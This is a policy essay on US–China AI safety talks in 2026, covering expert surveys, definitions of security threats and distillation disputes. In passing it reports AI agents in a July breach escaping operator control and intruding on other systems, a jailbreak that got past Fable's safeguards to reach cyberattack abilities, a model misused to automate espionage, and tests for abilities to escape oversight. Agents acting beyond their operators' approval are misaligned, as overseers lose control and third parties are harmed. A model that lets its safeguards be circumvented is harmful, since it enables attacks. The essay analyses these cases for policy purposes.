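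Fixing open-source software looks attractive because both countries run much of the same code, and a repair protects everyone who installs it. Kimmel notes that the subject might benefit from a statement of principles but requires close cooperation. The best tools for the work are also American. Brookings reports that Anthropic gave organisations in 15 countries access to its Mythos model so that they could strengthen their defences, but included no Chinese institution. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. The analyst Paul Triolo called such access "politically radioactive" in Washington. A joint statement might well be feasible, but joint repair work seems much less so, and a rating from 1 to 5 doesn't show which one a respondent had in mind.

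### What a 50 percent rating means

The experts answered on a scale from 1 to 5, but Kimmel reports feasibility as a percentage and gives no formula for the conversion. He may have divided the average score by 5, so that 2.5 becomes 50 percent. Or he may have measured how far the average lies between the lowest and highest possible scores, by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4, so that 3, the middle of the scale, becomes 50 percent.

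The second formula is more natural, because the first gives a topic 20 percent even if every expert chooses the worst rating. The table shows how much the results differ for seven respondents, whose ratings for a topic add up to between 7 and 35.

| Total from seven respondents | Average | Average ÷ 5 | (Average − 1) ÷ 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 2.43 | 49% | 36% |
| 18 | 2.57 | 51% | 39% |
| 21 | 3.00 | 60% | 50% |
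| 22 | 3.14 | 63% | 54% |

A topic needs at least 18 points to score above 50 percent if Kimmel divided by 5, and at least 22 if he used the full range, so a total from 18 to 21 passes only under the first formula. The choice of formula also affects how pessimistic the former officials seem. If Kimmel divided by 5, ten of the twelve topics averaged 2.5 or less, which is clearly pessimistic. If he used the full range, those ten averaged 3 or less, and some could have been exactly in the middle of the scale.

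The averages are also fragile because the groups are small. If one of the seven officials changed a rating from 1 to 5, the average would rise by 4/7, or about 0.57. In the group of six, it would rise by 4/6, or about 0.67. Both are larger than the half-point gap between the two cut-offs. A change that large is unusual, but a single point can be enough to move a topic below the cut-off. A topic with 22 points from the seven officials is above 50 percent by the stricter formula, but it would not be if one official lowered their rating by one point. Kimmel writes that the two successful topics "eked out" their ratings, which suggests that they were close to the cut-off.

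A rating of 50 percent on this scale also isn't the same as an even chance of success. One former diplomat might choose 3 to mean "about as likely as not", and another might mean "better than most of what I worked on". *Barriers and facilitators towards implementing the Sepsis Six care bundle (BLISS-1)*, a hospital study that used similar rating scales, dealt with this problem by using medians and by first working out each group's typical answer to see what stood out from it. Kimmel could do the same. The median of seven ratings is the fourth highest, so one extreme answer can't move it far. A baseline for each group would help even more here, because the Track 2 respondents gave higher ratings almost everywhere and a negotiator needs to know which topics they singled out.

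The ranking can also depend on how feasibility and value are combined. Suppose one topic scores 2 for feasibility and 5 for value, and another scores 4 and 3. Adding the scores gives a tie at 7, while multiplying them puts the second topic ahead, 12 to 10. Multiplying is closer to what a negotiator cares about, because even a vital subject is worth little in negotiations if talks can't make progress on it, though the ratings are too rough to justify precise arithmetic.

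The question about value also fits poorly with the decision it is supposed to inform. Kimmel asked how important each topic was for reducing risk, but a topic can be very important and still gain little from talks, because each government can do most of the work at home. American officials can require American models to refuse questions about pathogens without Beijing's help, but they need that help if they want Chinese models to refuse as well. A rating of value should measure the benefit of that cooperation.

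### Who answered, and who didn't

The way Kimmel chose his experts is a bigger problem than the size of his groups. *Impact of plain packaging of tobacco products on smoking in adults*, a study based on the judgment of 33 tobacco-control experts, cites earlier work that found that five or six people per group are enough for a group estimate. Kimmel's groups of seven and six meet that standard. But the tobacco researchers found their experts through the editorial lists of journals and the leadership of a scientific society, and they published the experts' competing interests. Kimmel used his own contacts, plus referrals for the Track 2 group.

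This matters because people who have worked together often learn the same lessons. If several of the seven sat through the same failed talks, their low ratings are partly the same experience counted several times. The Track 2 respondents, by contrast, were likely to be somewhat optimistic whatever the topics, because people who doubt that dialogue works are unlikely to spend years on unofficial dialogues.

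Former diplomats should know more about what official talks can achieve, and safety specialists should know more about which dangers are serious. One could therefore use only the diplomats' ratings for feasibility and only the specialists' ratings for value. The diplomats' feasibility ratings favour nuclear risk and open-source software, so this would probably weaken the case for starting with CBRNe, unless the specialists rated its value much higher.

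Feasibility also depends on what Beijing will accept, but none of the seven former officials had worked for Beijing. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), by a Chinese scholar, partly fills this gap. It divides the possible subjects into misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks such as the effects of AI on employment. Xiao considers misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation and would begin with cyberattacks and biological misuse. Her choice, made without his survey, is close to Kimmel's cluster.

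Xiao suggests that systemic risks may be the least politically sensitive of her subjects, and so the easiest place for the governments to show goodwill, a possibility that a ranking based on serious risks would tend to miss. Her examples include protecting children and retraining workers. Such talks would do little about catastrophic risks, but they might get officials used to working together. They might equally let both governments announce good news while putting off the harder subjects.

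Xiao is one scholar at a university centre and doesn't speak for the Chinese government, which she criticises for not publishing a clear agenda. Her agreement with Kimmel is encouraging, but it can't show what Chinese officials would say in private.

*The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* (Knol, Slottje and colleagues, 2010) describes the main purpose of formally consulting experts as providing "a temporary summary of the limited available knowledge" until better research is available. Kimmel's survey is less formal than the procedure Knol and colleagues recommend, but it can reasonably be used for the same purpose. It gives only weak evidence that the fourth topic on the list deserves to rank below the first.

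### The trouble with sharing weapons tests

Both countries want to stop bioterrorism, but its details may still be unsafe to discuss. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, chose subjects by asking what could go wrong if rivals worked on them together. Cooperation might make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They checked four areas of research for these four risks.

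Evaluations, which measure what a model can do, were one of the harder areas in the survey. Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities can involve information that governments keep secret. Good testers also use special techniques to get the best performance out of a model, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own. Even a simple numerical test can help someone who wants to build a dangerous system, because they can use it to measure their progress.

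This is awkward for Kimmel, whose preferred subject depends on such tests. It is also a little surprising, because Saad Siddiqui was a lead author of both this paper and the earlier one, in which he and his co-authors recommended dangerous-capability evaluations as a subject for governments in January 2025. The two papers are compatible, since the earlier one was about where the countries agree and the later one was about the risks of sharing. Bucknall and colleagues also say that governments need not avoid the harder areas.

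They found verification research and protocols easier. Verification research looks for ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and best practices. They mostly record what both sides already know, so delegates can discuss them without giving away much. Their weakness is political, because countries and companies often use the writing of standards to advance their own interests.

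The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Topics for Track IIs* makes similar recommendations for unofficial talks. It favours safety methods that do little to make models more capable, such as ways to detect when a system is behaving abnormally. It also recommends sharing technical details of some evaluations, specifically tests for abilities that could help a misaligned model escape oversight. These tests reveal less about weapons than a test involving pathogens would.

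These distinctions suggest that delegates discussing Kimmel's cluster could begin with procedures: which models a developer should test for biological risks, how early, who sees the results, and what happens when a model fails. They could discuss all of this without describing a pathogen. Discussion of the test questions and the techniques for extracting dangerous answers could wait, perhaps indefinitely.

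In the early 1960s, the United States shared safety technology in an even more sensitive field when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because both sides clearly benefited and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. A procedure for testing models could meet both conditions, but a detailed biological test would probably fail the second.

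### One working group, starting small

Kimmel recommends that the governments begin with the most manageable subjects and consider a working group on one or two of them. The group would start with information sharing that requires little of either side and move gradually to "genuine technical and political cooperation". He wants officials to tell each other directly about the incidents and risks their governments have observed and what they learned about managing them. He also suggests asking the public and outside experts to comment on the agenda.

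Besides being cautious, starting with low-stakes exchanges lets the delegations judge each other's expertise in each round, as Sheehan suggests, before either has disclosed anything valuable. If one delegation sends only prepared statements, the other can stop there. Kimmel doesn't say what would have to happen before the group moved to the next stage, though, and without such a condition it could exchange generalities for years.

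Kimmel's survey supports the narrow scope better than it supports the choice of CBRNe. If experienced negotiators doubt that most topics can succeed, a broad agenda mainly adds subjects on which the talks can fail. The choice between CBRNe and nuclear risk is closer. Nuclear risk has the better record, and the former officials have confidence in it. CBRNe probably offers more new safety work, since the governments haven't even agreed on a principle there, and Bessent's stated purpose, Xiao's ranking and the survey all support it. Kimmel's limit of two subjects would allow a group to take both, with nuclear specialists and biologists meeting separately.

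Kimmel also rejects Plan A, a proposal for a far-reaching US–China deal, as unrealistic, and says that AI safety specialists must improve their messages to policymakers who have been through years of failed talks. By his own figures, these policymakers need little persuading that the risks matter, but they do need a reason to think that this dialogue will go better than the previous ones.

### The objection that talks serve delay

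Some Americans would reject the talks altogether because they think China gains from the talking itself. As Kimmel explains their reasoning, Beijing has an incentive to concede very little in direct negotiations, and long negotiations delay changes to the status quo. In some fields, China almost certainly prefers the status quo. A Chinese delegation could therefore succeed by prolonging the talks without agreeing to anything.

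He adds that Americans may want empty talks as well. Either government might use a dialogue to pad out the results of a difficult summit, look like a responsible power or put off binding rules. Critics of Beijing also point to its slow, inadequate enforcement of earlier cyber and trade commitments, the distillation of American models and the spread of Chinese open-weight models.

McGuire goes further, arguing that Beijing sees AI dialogues as a way to get technology it needs to catch up, so the United States could lose part of its lead as well as time. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor in May that a dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property. The disagreement doesn't follow party lines. James Lankford, a Republican, supported the administration's plan, and Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to it but wanted details.

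Kimmel concedes many of the critics' complaints but divides the subjects into three groups. Export controls should stay in economic talks, where they already have a place. The two countries will never agree on censorship, so Washington should prepare countermeasures at home and promote American AI abroad. On the remaining subjects, cooperation would protect both countries, and the complaints don't show that pursuing it is pointless.

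This is a good answer to anyone who thinks cooperation has no value, but a weaker one to the charge of delay, which is about what the United States might give up to keep talking. If Washington went on making policy as before, a slow dialogue would take up little more than officials' time. McGuire's position depends on this, since he would accept narrow talks as long as export controls became stricter at the same time.

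China may not accept talks on those terms. Xiao suggests that both governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. This is a modest courtesy for a single meeting, but when a group meets every few months, nearly every date is shortly before a meeting, and the courtesy could become a lasting freeze on American restrictions even if no delegate asked for one. The critics are right to worry about this, and Kimmel's sorting of subjects doesn't prevent it, because a sanction in an economic dispute can also disrupt talks on pathogens.

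The United States could reduce the danger by stating at the start that restrictions will continue on their own schedule, and by deciding in advance when it would leave. Sheehan says it should walk away if Chinese officials are interested only in trading safety for chips. Stalling is harder to recognise than open bargaining, but a narrow group makes it easier to recognise. For example, after three meetings on testing for biological risks, American specialists should be able to tell whether their counterparts have described any procedures of their own.

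## Agreeing what counts as a security threat

On most AI subjects, delegates would first have to agree on whether the issue is a security threat. At the end of August, a Chinese state media account demanded that they decide this jointly. Biological weapons are an exception, because delegates would not need to argue about whether an engineered plague is a security threat.

### The conditions from Yuyuan Tantian

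On Sunday 30 August, the CCTV-linked account Yuyuan Tantian (2026) set two conditions for the talks in a post on the messaging app WeChat titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". The account said negotiators must separate "genuine security threats" from "mere technological competition", with all participants drawing the line together, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). It also said the United States must prove that its rules are "equally effective against its own companies", in the translation that the Center for American Progress quotes.

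The writers suggested that, to provide such proof, Washington should investigate its own companies, publish the rules of their "identification mechanisms" and submit them to third-party audits before asking China to restrict model releases and disclose risks.

Bloomberg describes Yuyuan Tantian as an account that often signals official policy thinking, and CAP writes that observers widely took the post as a statement of Chinese conditions. But the post was not a government position. In an article that appeared four days later, Xiao Qian regretted that Beijing had published no clear agenda, so she evidently didn't count the post as one. Airing conditions through a media account also lets a government drop them later without publicly reversing itself. American negotiators therefore had good reason to take the post seriously without treating its wording as final.

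Much of the post is about Anthropic. It opens by contrasting Dario Amodei's hopes for a world almost free of disease and poverty with a warning from China's industry ministry. The ministry had said that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could send users' location and identity data to remote servers without their consent. The threat in this example is surveillance by a foreign company, while the American proposals for the talks mostly deal with terrorists and rogue agents.

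The writers also objected to the United States setting the boundaries of safety by itself and making them global rules. Other Chinese commentators shared this suspicion. According to Asia Times, the columnist Chen Xia argued that Washington was using the talks to lock other countries into a permanent disadvantage. An analysis from Fudan University examines the commercial interests behind Anthropic's policy positions.

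### Whether American rules bind American companies

CAP argues that the United States has "mostly already achieved" what the post demands of it. The table lists the demands alongside the facts CAP cites.

| Demand in the post | Facts that CAP cites | Position in early September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that bind American companies | Export controls took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6 | Partly met, through decisions about individual models |
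| Investigations | State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the July breach, and some members of Congress want hearings | Partly met, with no confirmed federal investigation |
| Published rules | Members of Congress and outside groups want the government to publish its framework for frontier models, and lawsuits seek to force it to | Not met |
| Third-party audits | An Illinois law requires them from January 2028 | Not met, and 16 months away in a single state |

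The export controls are the strongest item, because an American company lost a product it was already selling. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the government reportedly acted after a warning that Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards that gave access to abilities useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic objected that probably no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

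A Chinese official might instead see the restrictions as another attempt to keep technology out of Chinese hands that also happened to inconvenience Americans. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* links them to China in its headline, and Beijing complains about export controls. The restrictions are also hard to hold up as a standard for another country because they lasted only a few weeks. The Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach "volatile".

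CAP's best argument is that the American framework exempts Chinese open-weight models, so the United States restricts its own companies more than Chinese ones. But a secret framework can't provide much of the proof requested in the post. China publishes its rules for AI models, so its delegates could fairly ask why the Americans don't. Publishing the framework would provide better proof than anything CAP cites.

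CAP may also be answering a complaint that the writers didn't make. They allege that Anthropic's tools covertly collect data about users, so "identification mechanisms" probably means how the company identifies its users. Anthropic has blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services since 2025, so it has a reason to look for them. An audit of how dangerous a frontier model is, as in Illinois, wouldn't necessarily examine how the company identifies users.

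"Mostly already achieved" is therefore too generous. The condition was also less rigid than it sounded, because Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI on 20 September anyway.

### "Secure and controllable"

Agreeing on a shared definition of a security threat is harder, partly because the two governments use the same words for different things. Xi used several of these words in his July keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He devoted one of its four main parts to AI safety, according to Xiao, and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He said AI should be "secure and controllable" and urged countries to prevent "malicious use".

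The Chinese version of Xiao's article, from Tsinghua CISS, gives the official phrase as *anquan kekong*. *Anquan* covers both safety (preventing accidents) and security (protection against enemies). *Kekong*, or "controllable", can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, as Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies explains in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on the speech.

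Kimmel warns that one government may use such terms to mean protecting users and the other to mean protecting its own technology industry against foreign threats. He writes that an agreement on terms the parties define differently "carries little weight". For example, if both governments endorsed "secure and controllable" AI in power grids, American officials might take this as a promise to test the software, while a Chinese regulator could cite it as a reason to replace American software with Chinese.

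In the same speech, Xi objected to "placing one country's security over that of others", as quoted in Thorbecke's column in Jewish World Review. He therefore both supported cooperation on safety and criticized how Washington uses the idea of security, and each delegation could quote the part it preferred.

"Loss of control" (*shikong*) seems more precise. According to Arcesati, Xi's July speech was his first known use of the term for AI specifically. In January he had told the Politburo that future technologies in general might escape control. Xi also distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which may mean that he worries about flaws in the models themselves as well as about how people use them.

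Arcesati doubts that this is the fear, common among Western safety researchers, that a very capable system might pursue aims its makers never intended. An essay in the Communist Party's leading theory journal, published the day before the speech, suggests a wider idea of human control that includes preserving people's judgment and power. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in the same DigiChina collection, still sees a real change in attitude. Officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged, but they have more reason to show that they understand it now that those models are close to the frontier.

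Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of loss of control, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026). Writers generally understand it as the opposite of control, so anything that falls short of their definition of control counts as losing it. The disagreement is therefore about what control means. If it means that the operator can stop the system, OpenAI had lost control of its agents in July. A chatbot that always obeys its operator but discusses banned political subjects is also out of control if control means that the authorities can decide what a model tells the public.

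According to CAP, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has also noted that Chinese definitions of the term vary widely. CAP adds that a government can always find a way to avoid agreeing on a definition. The Americans weren't consistent either. Bessent talked about keeping models away from non-state actors, and CAP, which wanted to discuss loss of control, could only suggest that this might be an indirect way of raising it.

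Unofficial talks have already produced some work on terminology. Tsinghua CISS and Brookings have held 14 rounds of their dialogue on AI and international security since October 2019, and each side has released three reports on terms, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Officials could borrow from these reports, though experts can identify a disagreement over terms without resolving it. More than six years after the dialogue began, CISS published its finding that Chinese has no settled definition of "loss of control."

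During Xi's 2015 state visit to the United States, both governments promised not to conduct or support online theft of trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. Like the Yuyuan Tantian post, the promise depended on separating security from commerce. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. The word "genuine" in "genuine security threat" could lead to the same dispute about motives. A definition based on what an AI system has done, or on what tests show it can do, would leave less to argue about.

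### A joint definition that starts narrow

CAP recommends that the United States adopt the Chinese distinction as the basis for the talks. The two governments would define a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI narrowly at first and could widen the definition later. CAP's main candidate is loss of control, and it proposes that the Americans start with a technical briefing on the July breach to give everyone a real case to consider. It also cites a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could do serious harm, which is close to a definition based on tests.

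This is sensible diplomacy. The Americans give up little by using a Chinese phrase, and doing so helps answer the complaint that they decide alone what counts as a threat. Starting with a narrow scope also lets the two governments agree on something before they discuss the subjects that divide them.

But CAP wants the definition to identify threats that would require steps to moderate the speed of AI development. The more a definition obliges governments to do, the narrower they will want it to be. They could agree to include near misses and uncertain cases if an event that met the definition led only to a phone call, but they would dispute the wording closely if it obliged their companies to slow down. It would be easier to agree on two thresholds, a low one for telling the other government about an event and a much higher one for restricting a model.

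A narrow definition could also cause trouble for the United States, which justifies its chip restrictions on national security grounds. If it signed a text listing only rogue agents and terrorism as genuine threats, Chinese diplomats could quote that text against the restrictions. The Americans would need the text to say that the definition applies only to this dialogue. Chinese negotiators might resist that, because much of what they want seems to be a limit on what Washington can call "security".

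CAP is also optimistic about timing, since it wants the governments to attempt a definition at the September meeting. The statement that humans must control nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate, even though few reasonable people would argue against it. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* attributes the delay partly to China's wariness of American proposals for reducing risk and partly to its need to distance itself from Russia, which had opposed similar language elsewhere. A definition of security threats would affect many more interests. Agreeing on a few examples in September would have been more realistic.

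### What the Tsinghua scholars proposed

Xiao suggests a way to make progress without a general definition. Her three categories (misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks) come from the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The categories sort risks by source, so delegates wouldn't have to decide which threats are "genuine" before discussing them. Because the categories come from an international report, neither government would be imposing its vocabulary on the other.

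For misuse, she proposes that the governments identify categories of critical infrastructure to protect, and that they explore voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities involving AI. Two governments that can't agree on a definition of "security" might still agree that nobody should use AI agents to attack a hospital. Listing categories such as hospitals, instead of particular sites, would avoid giving attackers a set of targets.

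Governments would probably leave their own spying off the list, though, and they would face no penalty for breaking it because it is voluntary. Xiao's misuse category also includes coordinated responses to AI-generated disinformation. American officials would find that hard to accept from a government that censors political speech, so the two sides would disagree about definitions even in her most promising category.

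For malfunctions, she wants a joint technical working group that meets regularly, because the models keep changing. It would discuss how to test models, classify risks, report incidents and release models responsibly. She reasons that companies, universities and safety groups hold much of the knowledge about frontier models, while governments have the authority to act in a crisis. She calls this the "expertise-authority gap". She would begin with emergency contact points between agencies, since neither government yet has the capacity for a more elaborate system.

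She also asks for safe places, online or in third countries, where researchers can disagree openly without fearing trouble with travel or work later. This matters especially for definitions, because scientists can't work out whether they mean the same thing by "loss of control" if they have to defend their government's position every time they speak.

Sun Chenghao proposes that the two countries develop tiers of risk that a broader range of countries could accept. He hopes that working on shared risks will help them see each other as "co-risk bearers" and not only as competitors, Xiao and colleagues report. Tiers would suit CAP's gradual approach, because governments could agree on the highest tier without settling the lower ones. Sun's list of technical risks includes both loss of control over advanced systems and "hallucinations", the false statements that models present as fact. The two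 countries would need tiers to separate these risks, because only loss of control belongs on an emergency line between governments.

### An illustrative test of two definitions

The following definitions are invented for illustration, and neither government has proposed them.

- **Narrow:** an AI system is a security threat if it has caused mass deaths or the failure of critical infrastructure, or if tests that both governments accept show that it could.
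- **Broad:** an AI system or practice is a security threat if either government believes that it could seriously weaken the country, including its economy.

The table applies them to three cases: a breach like the one in July that does no lasting damage, a Chinese company's release of an open-weight model as good at cyberattacks as Mythos, and a Chinese company's distillation of an American model. The last column is an inference from what officials and commentators in each country have said.

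| Case | Narrow definition | Broad definition | Likely disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue-agent breach | Only if tests show that the agents could disable critical infrastructure | Yes | The developer's government would call it a company's accident, and the victim's government would call it a threat |
| Powerful open-weight model | Yes, if the tests show that it could cause such damage | Yes for Washington, disputed by Beijing | Whether the danger lies in releasing the model or in misusing it |
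| Distillation | No | Yes for Washington, no for Beijing | Whether copying a model's abilities is a security matter or ordinary competition |

The narrow definition could exclude the kind of incident that made the talks seem urgent. Delegates could fix this by adding any case in which an AI system breaks into someone else's computers without its operator's approval, whatever the damage. Both governments have a reason to accept this, because neither can know whose agents will escape next.

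The broad definition would cover distillation, as American officials might want, but it would also let Beijing argue that export controls on chips are a security threat because they weaken China. Beijing could add Mythos, since Bloomberg reports that Chinese officials fear the United States could use such a model against them and question why Anthropic denies China access for normal purposes. The delegations would then return to the grievances that filled the Geneva talks.

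The open-weight model is the hardest case, because the dispute is about values as well as facts. Joint tests could show how well the model attacks software, but not whether that danger outweighs the benefit of letting everyone use it, including defenders. An open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain the July breach, according to Xiao. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, thinks the greater danger is a future in which a few companies control the best AI. He wants the most advanced systems to reach everyone "in an open and cheap way", according to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026).

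Beijing also has to decide whether to license such models, lock them down or let companies release them, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, predicted in June that China would have a model equal to Mythos before the end of the year. If he was right, the governments would have at most a few months after the September talks to agree on a test before they needed it.

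## Deciding whether to raise distillation and chips

American officials wanted to raise distillation in September even though Beijing regards it as ordinary competition. In an essay for Foreign Policy in Focus, Khalid argues that this could prevent progress on the rest of the agenda. Reuters had reported three agenda items. Khalid describes two of them, monitoring cyberattacks and self-policing by laboratories, as problems that both governments have, but he calls the third, distillation, "a grievance". If distillation set the tone of the talks, he writes, the United States would get nothing it came for, and American networks and companies would be harmed long before anyone in Beijing was.

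### Khalid's case for rules of conduct

Khalid wants the governments to agree on conduct instead. They would list the kinds of civilian infrastructure that neither side may attack, and decide in advance how each would respond if an AI system acted without orders from either government. He also wants both governments to write rules on what AI vendors must detect, log and report. None of these proposals would require either country to give up models or chips.

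Khalid thinks Washington is badly placed to ask for more than that. In June, the news site TechCrunch reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was preparing Anthropic's Mythos for offensive cyber operations, with about half a dozen of the company's engineers working at the agency. American officials use Mythos as their benchmark when they warn about future Chinese models, so they would be asking China to forgo something their own government was about to use. Khalid adds that the administration had spent much of the year fighting Anthropic. In February it ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models because Anthropic had refused a contract clause permitting all lawful government uses. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, but a federal judge blocked the label in late August.

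This is a good argument against demanding that China renounce a capability. It supports Khalid's own plan less clearly, because a government preparing AI for attacks will also be careful about which targets it rules out.

Khalid expects readers to object that China has already used AI against American interests. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a suspected Chinese state-linked group had used Claude to automate an espionage campaign against roughly 30 organisations. (Khalid writes that the group issued thousands of requests a second, a figure Anthropic first announced but soon corrected to thousands of requests, often several per second.) He agrees that the case belongs on the agenda, but points out that the spies used an American model through a commercial interface, and that Anthropic caught them without the help of an export rule. He concludes that screening customers by nationality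 would not have stopped the campaign, while rules on detection and reporting might have.

He then claims that such rules "only work if both capitals write them", but his example doesn't support this. Congress doesn't need Beijing's agreement to require Anthropic, an American company, to log and report suspicious use, and Anthropic caught the group without any Chinese rule. China's cooperation would matter for attacks that run on Chinese companies' servers, but less for open-weight models, since a developer can't monitor a copy that someone else has downloaded.

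### What the H200 episode shows

Khalid's other main evidence concerns chips. In December 2025, the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 AI chip to China in return for 25 percent of the proceeds. According to Khalid, Beijing responded by telling customs agents to block the chips and Chinese companies to pause their orders. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for such chips had by then fallen from 95 percent to zero, according to its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Khalid infers that export controls had not slowed China's move to its own chips, and that the American concession came "after the customer had stopped needing the product".

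But if Chinese AI companies no longer needed Nvidia's chips, Beijing would not have had to tell them to hold their orders. The fall to zero proves little about demand, because a company barred from selling its best products in a country will lose its market there however much people want them. The episode does show that Beijing was willing to make its companies go without useful chips for the sake of self-sufficiency.

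That is enough to support Khalid's point that Beijing won't trade away self-sufficiency. He believes American negotiators meant to use the distillation accusation as leverage over market access, procurement and cross-border data. If Beijing turned away chips its companies wanted, it probably wouldn't restrain those companies in exchange for easier access to American customers.

### The fifteen days between Fable 5 and Kimi K3

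On 16 July the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot claimed that K3 performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5, then the most advanced widely available model (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House technology director, accused Moonshot of running a covert industrial campaign to build K3 with know-how from Anthropic.

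Khalid responds by pointing out that Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 on 1 July, which left Moonshot fifteen days to collect the model's answers, train on them and release K3. He quotes Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute, who said there was "just not even frankly time". According to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Moonshot employee Randy Xia had made the same argument in July, joking that the company must have set a Guinness world record.

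"Since July 1" is wrong, though the window was only about three days longer. Anthropic first released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, as Harvey (2026) reported in *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*. It disabled the model for all customers on 12 June, after the government's export-control directive, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Moonshot could therefore have used the public model for those three days as well as the fifteen in July, and could have worked with the June data while the model was offline.

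More importantly, a company can use distillation on a model it has already partly trained. Developers first train a large model on an enormous amount of text, which takes months, and then refine it with far fewer examples of good answers. Moonshot could have finished the first stage before Fable 5 existed and used Fable's answers only in the second.

Collecting enough answers needn't take long. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from over 3,500 fraudulent accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model describes refining several smaller models on about 800,000 examples. At Alibaba's peak rate, a company could gather that many in less than seven hours. Moonshot would have had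 to rush to refine and test a model as large as K3 in the remaining time, and nothing public shows that it did so. The timing rules out the claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable 5, but Fable 5 could still have helped.

It also has no bearing on older models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February, Anthropic had already attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, which it said had used hundreds of fraudulent accounts to study Claude's coding, reasoning and use of tools. Anthropic traced the exchanges by matching data about the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Moonshot had been collecting Claude's answers for months, so it could have benefited from Anthropic's work without using Fable 5.

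Khalid cites a better argument from Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute, who says that if copying outputs were sufficient, every laboratory would already be at the frontier. Moonshot credits K3's own architecture. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers who defended the company in July pointed to its technical innovations and the lack of evidence against it. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that K3 challenged the idea that Chinese laboratories are "just distilling American intelligence". The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought that distillation, probably including distillation from Fable, was clearly part of K3's story but "nothing close to the whole story". His view fits the evidence best, because copying can save a company a lot of time and money even though, as Lambert shows,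 it isn't enough by itself.

### The advisory of 8 September

Khalid wrote on 14 September that the administration had published no proof of its accusation. Six days earlier, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from American models since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

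The agencies allege that the companies sent requests through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations", which hide a user's location. The companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers, and when an American company blocked one route, their software switched to another. They also checked the quality of the answers in case the American company had tampered with them. The agencies also say that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product.

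The agencies contradict the conclusion of Khalid's timing argument, writing that Moonshot had "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. Their passage on Moonshot gives no dates or amounts for that data and doesn't explain how Moonshot did this in time. But their account makes the fifteen days less important, because it dates Moonshot's activity to mid-2025 and lists models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI among its targets. The agencies also write that Moonshot used the answers for fine-tuning, a late stage of training where a few days of data could help.

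Anthropic added a little support on 10 September. The overview of *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one case of illicit distillation involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model, but doesn't name the company responsible.

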